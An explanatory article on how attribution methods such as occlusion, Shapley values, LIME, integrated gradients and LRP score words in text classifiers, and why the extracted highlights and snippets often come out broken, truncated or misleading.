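# How Reliable Are Attribution Methods for Explaining Text Classifiers?

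## What does an attribution method claim about a text classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. It may separate spam from ordinary mail, label a film review positive or negative, or match a medical abstract to one of several conditions. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which choose a category through a long series of multiplications and additions that nobody can read as a reason. Attribution methods try to make this process easier to understand by giving each piece of the input an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Software then colours the high-scoring words within the full text (a highlight) or prints them on their own (a snippet).

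Attribution methods are appealing because they can reveal flaws that a classifier's accuracy does not. In an early example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But for one post, the attribution method gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a superficial cue that predicts the label in the training data.

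The meaning of a word's attribution score depends on how the method defines "contributed." At least half a dozen definitions are in common use, and the same word can count for a label under one definition and against it under another.

### From a text to a list of scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word, called a subword. For example, it might cut "ailments" into "ailm" and "##ents", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. The network then turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language software. From a list of *T* tokens, the classifier computes *K* scores, one for each category, and assigns the text the label with the highest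 score.

An attribution method explains one of those *K* scores at a time, usually the winning one. Call it *f*. The result is a list of *T* numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_T$, one per token. Many methods add a bookkeeping rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here *x* is the text and *x′* is a reference input, such as an empty text. The scores must add up to the difference between the outputs for *x* and *x′*, a property called completeness. This makes each $\phi_i$ a share of that difference but does not determine how large each share should be, so a method needs further choices. Sarpong and Commey count five: what it means for a token to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the text, which altered copies of the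 text to try, and which rule to use for passing a quantity backwards through the network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Taking words away

A two-word text shows what these choices do. Suppose that a classifier's positive-sentiment score is 0 for an empty text, 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "not good". If the two words acted independently, "not good" would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The actual score is 3.5 lower because of an interaction, an effect that arises only when both words are present and can't be credited to either word alone. An attribution method gives each word a single number, so it has to include the −3.5 in one or both of those numbers.

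Occlusion is the simplest method. The user removes one token, runs the classifier again and records how far the score fell:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

Removing "good" from "not good" moves the score from −2 to −0.5, so occlusion gives "good" −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Removing "not" moves the score from −2 to 2, so "not" gets −4. Each word gets its own effect plus the full interaction between the two words. Because occlusion counts the interaction twice, the two words' scores sum to −5.5, although the difference between the text and the empty text is only −2.

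Shapley values avoid the double count. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players; here the players are tokens and the winnings are the classifier's score. Imagine building the text up from nothing, adding tokens in some order, and noting how much the score changes as each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, with *S* standing for any set of tokens that does not include token *i*, and *f(S)* for the score with only those tokens present:

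$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The words in "not good" can be added in only two orders. Adding "good" first raises the score from 0 to 2, while adding it second lowers the score from −0.5 to −2, a change of −1.5. The average change for "good" is therefore +0.25. For "not", the two changes are −0.5 and −4, with an average of −2.25. The two averages sum to −2, as completeness requires, because each word is now assigned half of the interaction.

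Occlusion gives "good" a score of −1.5 and Shapley values give it +0.25, and both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures the word's effect in this text as it stands, where "good" is next to "not" and lowers the classifier's score. The Shapley value measures the word's average effect across versions of the text with more or fewer words, some of which don't contain "not". Sarpong and Commey call cases like this disagreement without error. They hold that when two methods are based on different choices, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5, so the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

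This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't much help someone who sees only the colour of "good" in the highlighted text. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often read attributions causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring token to affect the output more than a change to a low-scoring one. Someone who read the +0.25 that way would expect deleting "good" to lower the positive score slightly, but deleting it raises the score by 1.5.

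### Fitting a simple model around the text

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, for classifiers whose inner workings the user cannot inspect. It approximates the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be right near one particular text. The steps are these:

1. Switch random words off to make many perturbations, that is, altered copies of the text.
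2. Run the classifier on each copy and record its score.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

With *z* for a pattern of words switched on (1) or off (0), the linear model is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise

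$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original (cosine distance for text) and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty *Ω* keeps the explanation short by capping the number of words with non-zero coefficients. LIME treats the text as a bag of words, regardless of how the classifier works internally, so it keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together, and the explanation does not account for word order.

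"Not good" has only four versions, and LIME's coefficients depend on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the best-fitting line gives +0.25 to "good" and −2.25 to "not", the same as the Shapley values. This line predicts −1.125 for the full text, but the classifier's score is −2, so completeness fails. With almost no weight on the empty text, the version furthest from the original, the coefficients move to −1.5 and −4, the same as occlusion. The width of the neighbourhood, which readers of the highlights don't see, therefore determines whether "good" gets a positive or negative coefficient.

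Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weighting removes this freedom. They start from three requirements. The linear model must match the classifier on the original text. A missing feature must get a score of zero. And if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. LIME's own weighting does not produce them, but another one does:

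$$\pi(z) = \frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{|z|}\,|z|\,(T-|z|)}$$

Here |*z*| is the number of tokens present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must be exact for both. In the example, this sets $\phi_0$ to 0 and the sum of the two scores to −2. Considered alone, the words would get scores of 2 and −0.5. Their sum is 3.5 too high, and least squares subtracts half of the excess from each, leaving +0.25 and −2.25. Lundberg and Lee named the general approach SHAP and this way of estimating the scores Kernel SHAP. A text of *T* tokens has $2^T$ versions, and Zafar and colleagues note that trying them all is already infeasible at around 30 tokens. Kernel SHAP is useful in practice because the software can run the classifier on only a small sample of them.

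The uniqueness result holds only once the user has decided what "absent" means, and text offers no natural choice. Zafar and colleagues replace a dropped token with the tokenizer's symbol for an unknown word. One could also delete the token and close the gap, or fill the gap with words that plausibly fit there. Lundberg and Lee use the last approach to define SHAP values, scoring a partial text by the average score over inputs that agree with the part that remains. They then approximate this average by assuming that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey stress that filling gaps independently of the rest gives the same Shapley values as filling them in context only when the features are independent, and neighbouring words rarely are. Crude removal also produces off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any text in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's scores on them may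 mean little.

### Following the slope

The methods described so far need only the classifier's outputs. Another group uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Gradients can be computed efficiently in neural networks because training depends on them.

For the example, picture each word with a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with *g* for the "good" dial and *n* for the "not" dial. The simplest smooth function that passes through the four known scores is

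$$f(g,n) = 2g - 0.5n - 3.5gn$$

A real network has hundreds of inputs per token, one for each number in the embedding, and its output may follow a quite different curve between the known points. The simpler function is still good enough to show how the methods work.

Gradient × input multiplies each input number by the slope of the output at the text itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

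With both dials at 1, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and the slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3.5 = −4. These match occlusion because this function is a straight line in either dial when the other stays fixed. Most networks don't have this property. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with the input at 1. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, nearly its whole range. But the curve is almost flat at 1, with a slope of only about 0.034, so gradient × input makes a decisive feature look almost irrelevant. This is called saturation. It could happen with a text when a classifier is already so sure of its label that small changes to any one word barely affect the output.

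Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the slope along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

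In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, while Zafar and colleagues mention the embedding of the unknown-word symbol. Each formula gives one result for each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these results.

In the example, both dials turn from 0 to 1 together. The slope for "good" falls steadily from 2 to −1.5, averaging +0.25, and the slope for "not" averages −2.25. These averages are the integrated gradients scores. They equal the Shapley values here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the entire change in output to $x_1$, while Shapley values give half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues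 concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the text "good" instead of the empty text, only "not" differs between the baseline and the input, and the scores become 0 for "good" and −4 for "not". These scores divide the difference between the classifier's outputs for "not good" and "good", which may well be the more natural comparison for someone who wants to know what effect the negation had.

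Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. These include completeness and implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. They also argue that, among path-following methods, only the one that uses a straight line treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four other sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results strengthen the mathematical case for the method but have no bearing on whether an all-zeros embedding, which corresponds to no word, is a sensible stand-in for a missing one.

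### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output and works back. The whole score begins as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the signal that unit *i* sent to unit *j*, its activation times the weight of the connection. If a unit with relevance 2 received signals of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores on the input add up to the score at the output. When signals nearly cancel, the rule can produce very large scores of opposite sign. With signals of 3 and −2.9, the same relevance of 2 would split into 60 and −58. Common versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

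*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) applied LRP to a network that sorts documents by topic. The procedure turns the words into vectors, runs the network forwards, passes relevance back to the input, and pools the relevance in each vector into a score for its word.

The four scores for "not good" do not determine what LRP would give, since that depends on how the network is wired. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP breaks implementation invariance, so its attributions can differ between networks that behave identically. Sarpong and Commey make the milder claim that LRP's standard rules keep this property on particular kinds of network, though specially made rules can break it. Two networks with identical behaviour should get identical explanations if the user is auditing which inputs lead to which outputs, but a user who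 wants to know how a particular network arrives at its answer has less reason to insist on that.

Transformers offer one more candidate, attention weights. In every layer the network rebuilds each token's representation as a weighted mixture of the others, and the weights are there to read off without further computation. Since a text passes through many layers, a technique called attention rollout multiplies the weights together, with $A^{(\ell)}$ for the table of weights in layer *ℓ* and *I* for the share that a token keeps of itself:

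$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against a label. They also describe how the network mixed information rather than how that information affected the score. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain decisions at all.

The table sets out how the methods differ in what they measure and what they require. The gradient figures use the two-dial function.

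| Method | What a token's score measures | What the user needs | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when the token leaves the full text | Outputs only | −1.5 | −4 |
| Shapley values | Average change when the token arrives, over all orders | Outputs only | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| LIME | Coefficient in a linear fit to altered copies | Outputs only | −1.5 to +0.25, by weighting | −4 to −2.25, by weighting |
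| Gradient × input | Slope at the text, times the input | Gradients | −1.5 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | Average slope on the way from the baseline, times the distance | Gradients | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| LRP | Share of the output score passed back to the token | The network's internals | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| Attention weights | How heavily the network drew on the token when mixing | The network's internals | Never negative | Never negative |

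### Selecting first and classifying second

All of these methods explain an existing classifier, whereas select-then-predict models build the explanation into the classifier. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some tokens, and a predictor decides the label from those tokens alone. The selected text is a rationale, which is the part of the input that a person or a method offers as the reason for a label. Each token is either selected or left out, with no graded score.

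Words outside the rationale cannot have influenced the predictor, a guarantee that no attribution score can give. The guarantee does not cover the selector, which receives the whole text, and the rationale does not explain why the selector chose those words. In principle, a selector could determine the label itself and signal it through its choice, for example by selecting a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that any claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as an explanation added afterwards.

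### From scores to what a reader sees

People rarely look at the raw scores. Four steps lie between the classifier and the reader, and only the first is the attribution method itself.

1. Score the tokens.
2. Merge subwords into words. If "ailm" has a score of 0.1 and "##ents" has 0.6, the word "ailments" gets 0.7 by adding, 0.35 by averaging and 0.6 by taking the larger. Adding has the best justification for methods with completeness, since the total survives. Zafar and colleagues use the same argument to add token scores up into scores for whole sentences.
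3. Select the top scores. The cut-off may be a fixed number of words, as in LIME, or a share of the text. In their experiments with readers, Zafar and colleagues highlighted the highest-scoring tokens or sentences until they had covered 10% of the text.
4. Display the result. Schuff and colleagues describe a colour map over the words as the most common form. The alternative is a snippet without the surrounding text, and Zafar and colleagues cite earlier work in which comprehension dropped considerably once the unimportant words were gone.

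Each step can change what a reader concludes. Suppose the Shapley values for "not good" are −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good", and the display has room for one word. If the software ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, it shows "not". If it shows only words with positive scores, it shows "good", even though the classifier scored the text at −2. Merging and selection can also leave fragments that make no sense to readers. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes attributions to state what counted as a feature, how they grouped features, and whether they clipped, normalised or thresholded the scores before display. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the classifier or the display.

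### Faithful, plausible, readable

A highlight or snippet can seem good because it is faithful, plausible or readable. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They also name readability. A snippet is readable if a person can easily read and understand it, whether or not it is faithful.

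An explanation can be faithful, plausible or readable without being the other two. If the newsgroup classifier really did rely on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", a snippet made of those three words is faithful, but it is barely readable and is not a plausible reason to call a post atheist. A fluent sentence from the same post might be readable and plausible but have had no influence on the label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such explanations can give users unjustified confidence in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason for doubt.

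Evidence of an explanation's faithfulness has to come from the model, for instance from deleting the highlighted words and checking how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can help people without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when its classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

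Occlusion and Shapley values can both be correct and still disagree, so it is unclear what a faithful highlight would be. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat-maps, their term for scores displayed over the input, as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant than others to the decision. They add that such maps assume the parts contribute independently, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. The words in "not good" don't contribute independently. Their interaction of −3.5 is larger in size than either word's separate effect, 2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". No one-word score can express that interaction, so any highlight of the two words has to misplace it.

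Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness will probably never be found, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two will differ for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input to a classifier but not for others.

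## Why do extracted snippets come out broken or cut off?

Attribution scores can be faithful to the classifier and still produce an unreadable snippet. Software has to merge the subwords, select the highest scores and display the result, and each of these steps can break the text. The easiest way to see this is to keep the scores fixed and change only these steps.

Imagine a classifier that sorts patients' comments on a medicine into "helped" and "did not help". An attribution method has scored one comment for the label "did not help", with these invented results:

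| Token | The | syrup | did | not | cure | my | ai | ##lm | ##ents | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | .02 | .05 | .01 | .30 | .22 | .03 | .04 | .02 | .21 | .15 |

Zafar and colleagues give the split of "ailments" as a real example of how the tokenizer of BERT, a widely used transformer, breaks up some words.

Suppose the display has room for four tokens. Top-k selection, which takes the *k* highest-scoring tokens wherever they are, shows "not cure ##ents .", so the reader has to guess what the syrup failed to cure. A fixed window instead takes the *k* neighbouring tokens with the highest total score. Here that is "not cure my ai", which totals .59 but stops inside a word. "Syrup did not cure" would have been much easier to read, but its total is only .58.

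Merging the subwords first gets rid of half words, but the result depends on the merging rule. Averaging the three pieces gives "ailments" .09, summing them gives .27, and taking the largest gives .21. With room for three words, "not" and "cure" get in every time. The remaining place goes to the full stop under averaging, because .15 is more than .09, and to "ailments" under the other two rules. The reader therefore sees either "not cure ." or "not cure ailments", from the same classifier and the same token scores. (Punctuation does sometimes score this high in practice, for reasons that have nothing to do with the display.)

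### Nothing rewards neighbouring tokens

Top-k selection picks the k tokens with the highest scores, regardless of where they appear in the text. It therefore produces a contiguous snippet only when those tokens happen to be next to each other.

A fixed window guarantees contiguous text but leaves out high-scoring words outside it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) compared windows with top-k selection on five datasets, using a select-then-predict system called FRESH. In FRESH, one model scores the words, a simple rule turns the scores into a rationale, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The paper reports the second classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. With attention scores, top-k did better on news topics (.91 against .88), windows did better on medical trial reports (.68 against .66), and the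 other three results differed by at most .01. With gradient scores, windows did better on four of the five datasets.

FRESH's second classifier performed almost as well when the snippets had to be contiguous, and people generally found contiguous snippets easier to read. But that classifier trains on the snippets, so it can learn to classify from them alone. The result doesn't directly apply to an attribution method that explains an existing classifier, which may have relied on two words too far apart to fit in one short snippet.

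Windows also have a set number of words, regardless of where phrases begin and end. After merging, the best three-word window in the example is "not cure my" under all three merging rules. The best four-word window is "not cure my ailments", which is a readable phrase, but the software cannot determine from the scores that the fourth word is needed to complete it.

Another approach is to penalise gaps. Lei and colleagues did this in a select-then-predict model from 2016, and Jain and colleagues use a slightly modified version of their penalty:

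$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \max\!\left(0, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the rationale includes token *t* and 0 otherwise, |*z*| is the number of tokens in the rationale, *L* is the length of the text, and *d* is the share of the text that the rationale should include. The first term penalises rationales that are too long. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected tokens, so it grows with every gap. The two *λ* values set the weight of each term.

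In these models the penalty is part of the training objective, but subtracting the second term from the scores in the syrup example illustrates its effect. The four scattered tokens total .88 and have three switches, so they score $.88 - 3\lambda_2/9$. The window "not cure my ai" has two switches and scores $.59 - 2\lambda_2/9$. The last four tokens, which spell "ailments.", total only .42 but have just one switch because they end where the text ends. The scattered tokens score highest until $\lambda_2$ reaches about 2.07, after which "ailments." does. It is contiguous and contains no half words, but it leaves out "not cure", the two highest-scoring tokens.

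The penalty is also hard to tune. Jain and colleagues ran 20 searches over the two *λ* values for each dataset, and many of the resulting models selected either the whole document or nothing. They ended up trimming these models' rationales to a fixed length *k*, which brings back the arbitrary cut-off that the penalty was supposed to replace.

### Merging rules differ between papers

Researchers combine subword scores into word scores in different ways. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, sums the scores of a word's pieces, which preserves the total that SHAP scores must add up to. Jain and colleagues also sum, but they use attention weights. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, takes the largest score among the pieces when comparing attribution methods with human rationales. Zafar and colleagues average the scores within a word, although they sum token scores to score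 sentences. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a study of models that read scanned documents, also average, so that a word does not look more important just because the tokenizer cut it into more pieces. They add that their field has no principled guidelines for choosing between tokens, words and lines.

No single rule for combining token scores into word scores works for every attribution method. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 1 only when "cure" and all three pieces of "ailments" are present. The four tokens are equally necessary, so each gets a Shapley value of .25. Summing gives "ailments" .75 and "cure" .25, which makes "ailments" look three times as important only because the tokenizer cut it into three pieces. If the software instead keeps or removes those pieces together, each word gets .5. Averaging the token scores gives each word .25, but the word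 scores no longer add up to the change in the classifier's output.

Summing does worse with occlusion. Removing any one of the three pieces of "ailments" lowers the score by 1, so their sum is 3. But removing the whole word also lowers the score by only 1, which is what averaging the three values or taking the largest would give.

The cleaner solution is to score whole words from the start. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with adding up the scores of a word's pieces, using language models, which predict the next word rather than a category. The method splits the network's internal state into one part for each piece of the input, either a subword or a whole word, and carries the parts forward to the output. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the pieces "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, which add up to 7.43, but "Catalonia" scores 6.38 as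 a unit. The total for the prompt hardly changes, because the other words gain about 0.2 each. In a second prompt, the surname "Darrieux" scores 4.12 as a unit and 6.05 as a sum, while the first name "Danielle" scores 1.85 as a unit and 1.30 as a sum. Averages and maximums of the piece scores don't match the unit scores in these cases either, so the software can't recover the unit scores from the pieces.

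*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares the two approaches on speech classifiers. When the researchers merged fine-grained scores into word scores, agreement between attributions from different set-ups never exceeded 0.6. Perturbing whole words was much more reliable. The fine-grained scores were for slices of sound rather than subwords, so the result supports word-level scoring for text only by analogy.

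Merging the pieces of a word makes a display easier to read, but it can also hide which piece influenced the decision. This matters in Turkish, where a suffix can make a verb negative. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) includes heatmaps in which word stems carry the broad meaning and suffixes shift the decision, for example towards a positive or negative label. The heatmaps are illustrations, so they show that suffixes can do this but not how often they do.

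The network also receives the word in pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do worse on texts with at least one split word than on texts with none. Split words tend to be rare, and rare words may be difficult for other reasons, so splitting may not be the whole cause. Still, someone debugging a classifier may want to see "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" separately, even though most readers would not.

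Token scores can also be summed or averaged over sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them, whereas Zafar and colleagues sum them. Suppose the comment about the syrup has a second sentence, "Awful.", with .25 for the word and .05 for the full stop. The first sentence has a sum of 1.05 and an average of .105, while "Awful." has a sum of .30 and an average of .15. Averaging therefore ranks "Awful." above the longer sentence, reversing the order given by summing.

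### Software can get word boundaries wrong

The software must identify where each word begins before it can merge subwords. BERT's tokenizer marks the pieces that continue a word, while the tokenizer for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, marks the pieces that start one. Grouping tokens by these markers usually works, but in a SHAP study of two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles, Ghosh had to correct run-together strings such as "tuesdayquoting", "nationalismfueled" and "dmnboasted".

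One likely cause is punctuation. A word that follows a hyphen has no space before it, so it may not get a start marker. If the software then strips the hyphen, "nationalism-fueled" becomes "nationalismfueled".

Ghosh's software splits such strings with a few rules of thumb. It cuts where a lower-case letter meets a capital, where punctuation or a hyphen suggests a break, and after common endings such as "day", "ing", "ed" and "ly" if the letters that follow could start a new word. The last rule separates "tuesday" from "quoting", but it could also split "daylight" into "day" and "light". The software also reduces "dmnboasted" to "boasted". If "dmn" had its own score, that score either disappears, so the total no longer adds up, or goes to "boasted". This matters because "boasted" is among the ten words with the largest average scores for one of the two classifiers.

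Boundary errors can also produce a snippet that looks normal. In the syrup example, the full stop has no space before it, so software that starts a new word only at a start marker would attach it to "ailments". If the software sums the two scores, "ailments" gets .27 + .15 = .42, which is higher than the .30 for "not". If it then strips the punctuation for display, the reader sees "ailments" as the most important word in the comment and can't tell that more than a third of its score comes from the full stop.

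Splitting text into sentences can also produce broken snippets. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* splits text at every line break before it looks for sentence endings. This is reasonable when line breaks separate paragraphs or list items, but it would cut most sentences into pieces in an email with a line break every 70 characters or so.

### A fixed budget fits only the average text

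Most displays limit how much text they highlight. Without a limit, a highlight could cover everything, and comparisons between methods would be unfair because longer highlights give the reader more information. But a fixed limit can cut off a sentence or a piece of evidence partway through.

In their experiments with readers, Zafar and colleagues limited highlights to 10% of the text. A single sentence was sometimes longer than that, so they cut it to fit. The film reviews in their data average 232 words and 10 sentences, so the limit for an average review is about 23 words, the length of one average sentence. Any longer sentence has to be cut. Their Wikipedia articles average 2,603 words, so the limit allows 11 or 12 sentences, and a cut affects a much smaller part of the highlight.

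In a comment of 30 tokens, the budget would be three tokens. If the sentence about the syrup ranked first and the software trimmed it from the end, the highlight would cover only "The syrup did". These tokens account for .08 of the sentence's total score of 1.05, and "not", the token with the highest score, would not be highlighted. Readers in the study could still see the full text, so trimming removed only highlighting. A snippet with the same budget would have omitted the rest of the sentence. Even with these cuts, people labelled texts somewhat more accurately with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words.

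Other studies base the budget on how much text people mark. Jain and colleagues set it to the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%, which gave 30% for film reviews. Human rationales in the test reviews covered 31% of the text on average, but the longest covered 91%. A 30% budget suits a typical review but would cut the longest rationale to about a third of its length.

A budget can also be too large. Mihaila compares methods by selecting the top 3 words in sentences from film reviews, 9 in social media posts and 15 in ungrammatical sentences. Each number is the average count of important words in the training data. If a text has fewer words than the budget, the software selects all of them. On the ungrammatical sentences, five of the thirteen comparison methods found every word that human annotators had marked, but only about a fifth of the words these methods selected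 were marked. We would expect this if the budget covered nearly the whole sentence. The highlight would then be complete and readable, but it wouldn't help anyone find the error.

Ties and repeated words can also use up a budget. When two tokens tie for the last place, Mihaila's procedure takes the earlier one, which makes the result reproducible but has no connection to the classifier. Zafar and colleagues point out that many highlighted tokens may be duplicates or synonyms. If a review contains "boring" four times, that word may fill a four-word budget.

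### Selected words lose the context that gives them their sense

Some snippets are misleading even though they contain only whole words, for example when the software prints only "good" from "not good". Mihaila notes that token scores may miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" and "over the moon". None of the words in "over the moon" expresses happiness by itself.

Some software removes common function words from its displays to reduce clutter, which can make this problem worse because lists of such words often include "not". In the syrup example, this filter would turn "not cure ailments" into "cure ailments", even though the snippet is supposed to explain the label "did not help".

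For a phrase like "not good", highlighting words in the full text is safer than extracting a snippet, because the reader can still see "not" even if it isn't coloured. But highlighting doesn't show whether the classifier combined the two words, because one score per word can't represent an interaction between them.

### Some text never reached the classifier

The classifier itself may also read only part of the text. Many transformers can process only a limited number of tokens, often 512, and a common way to deal with longer texts is to drop everything after the limit. Ghosh sets a limit of 256 tokens, which should rarely matter because the data consists of single sentences. Jain and colleagues' film reviews, however, average 728 tokens, so a cut at 512 would remove about 30% of an average review. A classifier with a 512-token limit would read less than a fifth of an average Wikipedia article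 in Zafar and colleagues' data.

Researchers can avoid cutting off long texts. BERT-type models learn a separate code for each position in a text, but only for 512 positions. When a medical abstract or a question-answering passage was longer than that, Jain and colleagues gave neighbouring tokens the same code (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on). This makes room for 1,024 tokens, but the codes no longer show which token in a pair came first. For the film reviews, some of which are longer than 2,000 tokens, they processed the text in blocks of 512 tokens and used a second network to combine the results.

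If the classifier drops the end of a text, the tokens there have no attribution scores. A highlight over the full document usually leaves them uncoloured, so they look the same as tokens that the classifier processed but that had little effect on its prediction. A reader who finds a clear but uncoloured statement of the diagnosis on page three may therefore conclude that the classifier ignored a passage it never received.

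The two kinds of cut can produce the same snippet. The software may have trimmed the text to "not cure my ai" for display, in which case the classifier received all of "ailments" and the software can safely restore the rest of the word. Or the text may have reached the input limit after "ai". The classifier then never received the word's other two pieces, and printing "ailments" would wrongly suggest that it did. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many tokens went into the classifier.

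### What better display can repair

Some of these faults need only better software, while others are already in the scores or in the classifier's input.

| Fault | What the display can do | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Half words | Extend the selection to whole words | The word's rank, which depends on the merging rule |
| Gaps between words | Show the words within the full text, or fill the gaps in grey | Whether the grey words had any influence |
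| Joined words | Copy the spelling from the original text | Scores that went to the wrong word |
| Clipped sentences | Finish the sentence in a lighter shade | Evidence elsewhere that did not fit the budget |
| Missing negation or idiom | Print the neighbouring words | Whether the classifier combined the words |
| Text beyond the input limit | Mark where the classifier stopped reading | The label, which the classifier chose without that text |

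Joined words are probably the easiest problem to fix. Many tokenizers can record where each token starts and ends in the original text, so the software can copy whole words from that text instead of rebuilding them from tokens. It would still need to recalculate any score it had assigned to the wrong word.

For the syrup example, a better display might print the whole sentence in grey, with "not", "cure" and "ailments" in a darker colour. This would be much easier to read than "not cure ##ents .", but no more faithful, because the scores behind it are the same. The display should make clear that the grey words are there only to help the reader. Otherwise, readers may think the classifier understood the comment, when the scores indicate only that three of its words mattered.

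Select-then-predict models need more care. FRESH is attractive because it guarantees that the snippet is the exact text its second classifier used to choose the label, so "not cure ." would be an accurate record of that input, however badly it reads. If the software adds "my ailments" in the same colour, the snippet no longer shows what the classifier received.

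## Why do scores land on punctuation, function words and scattered tokens?

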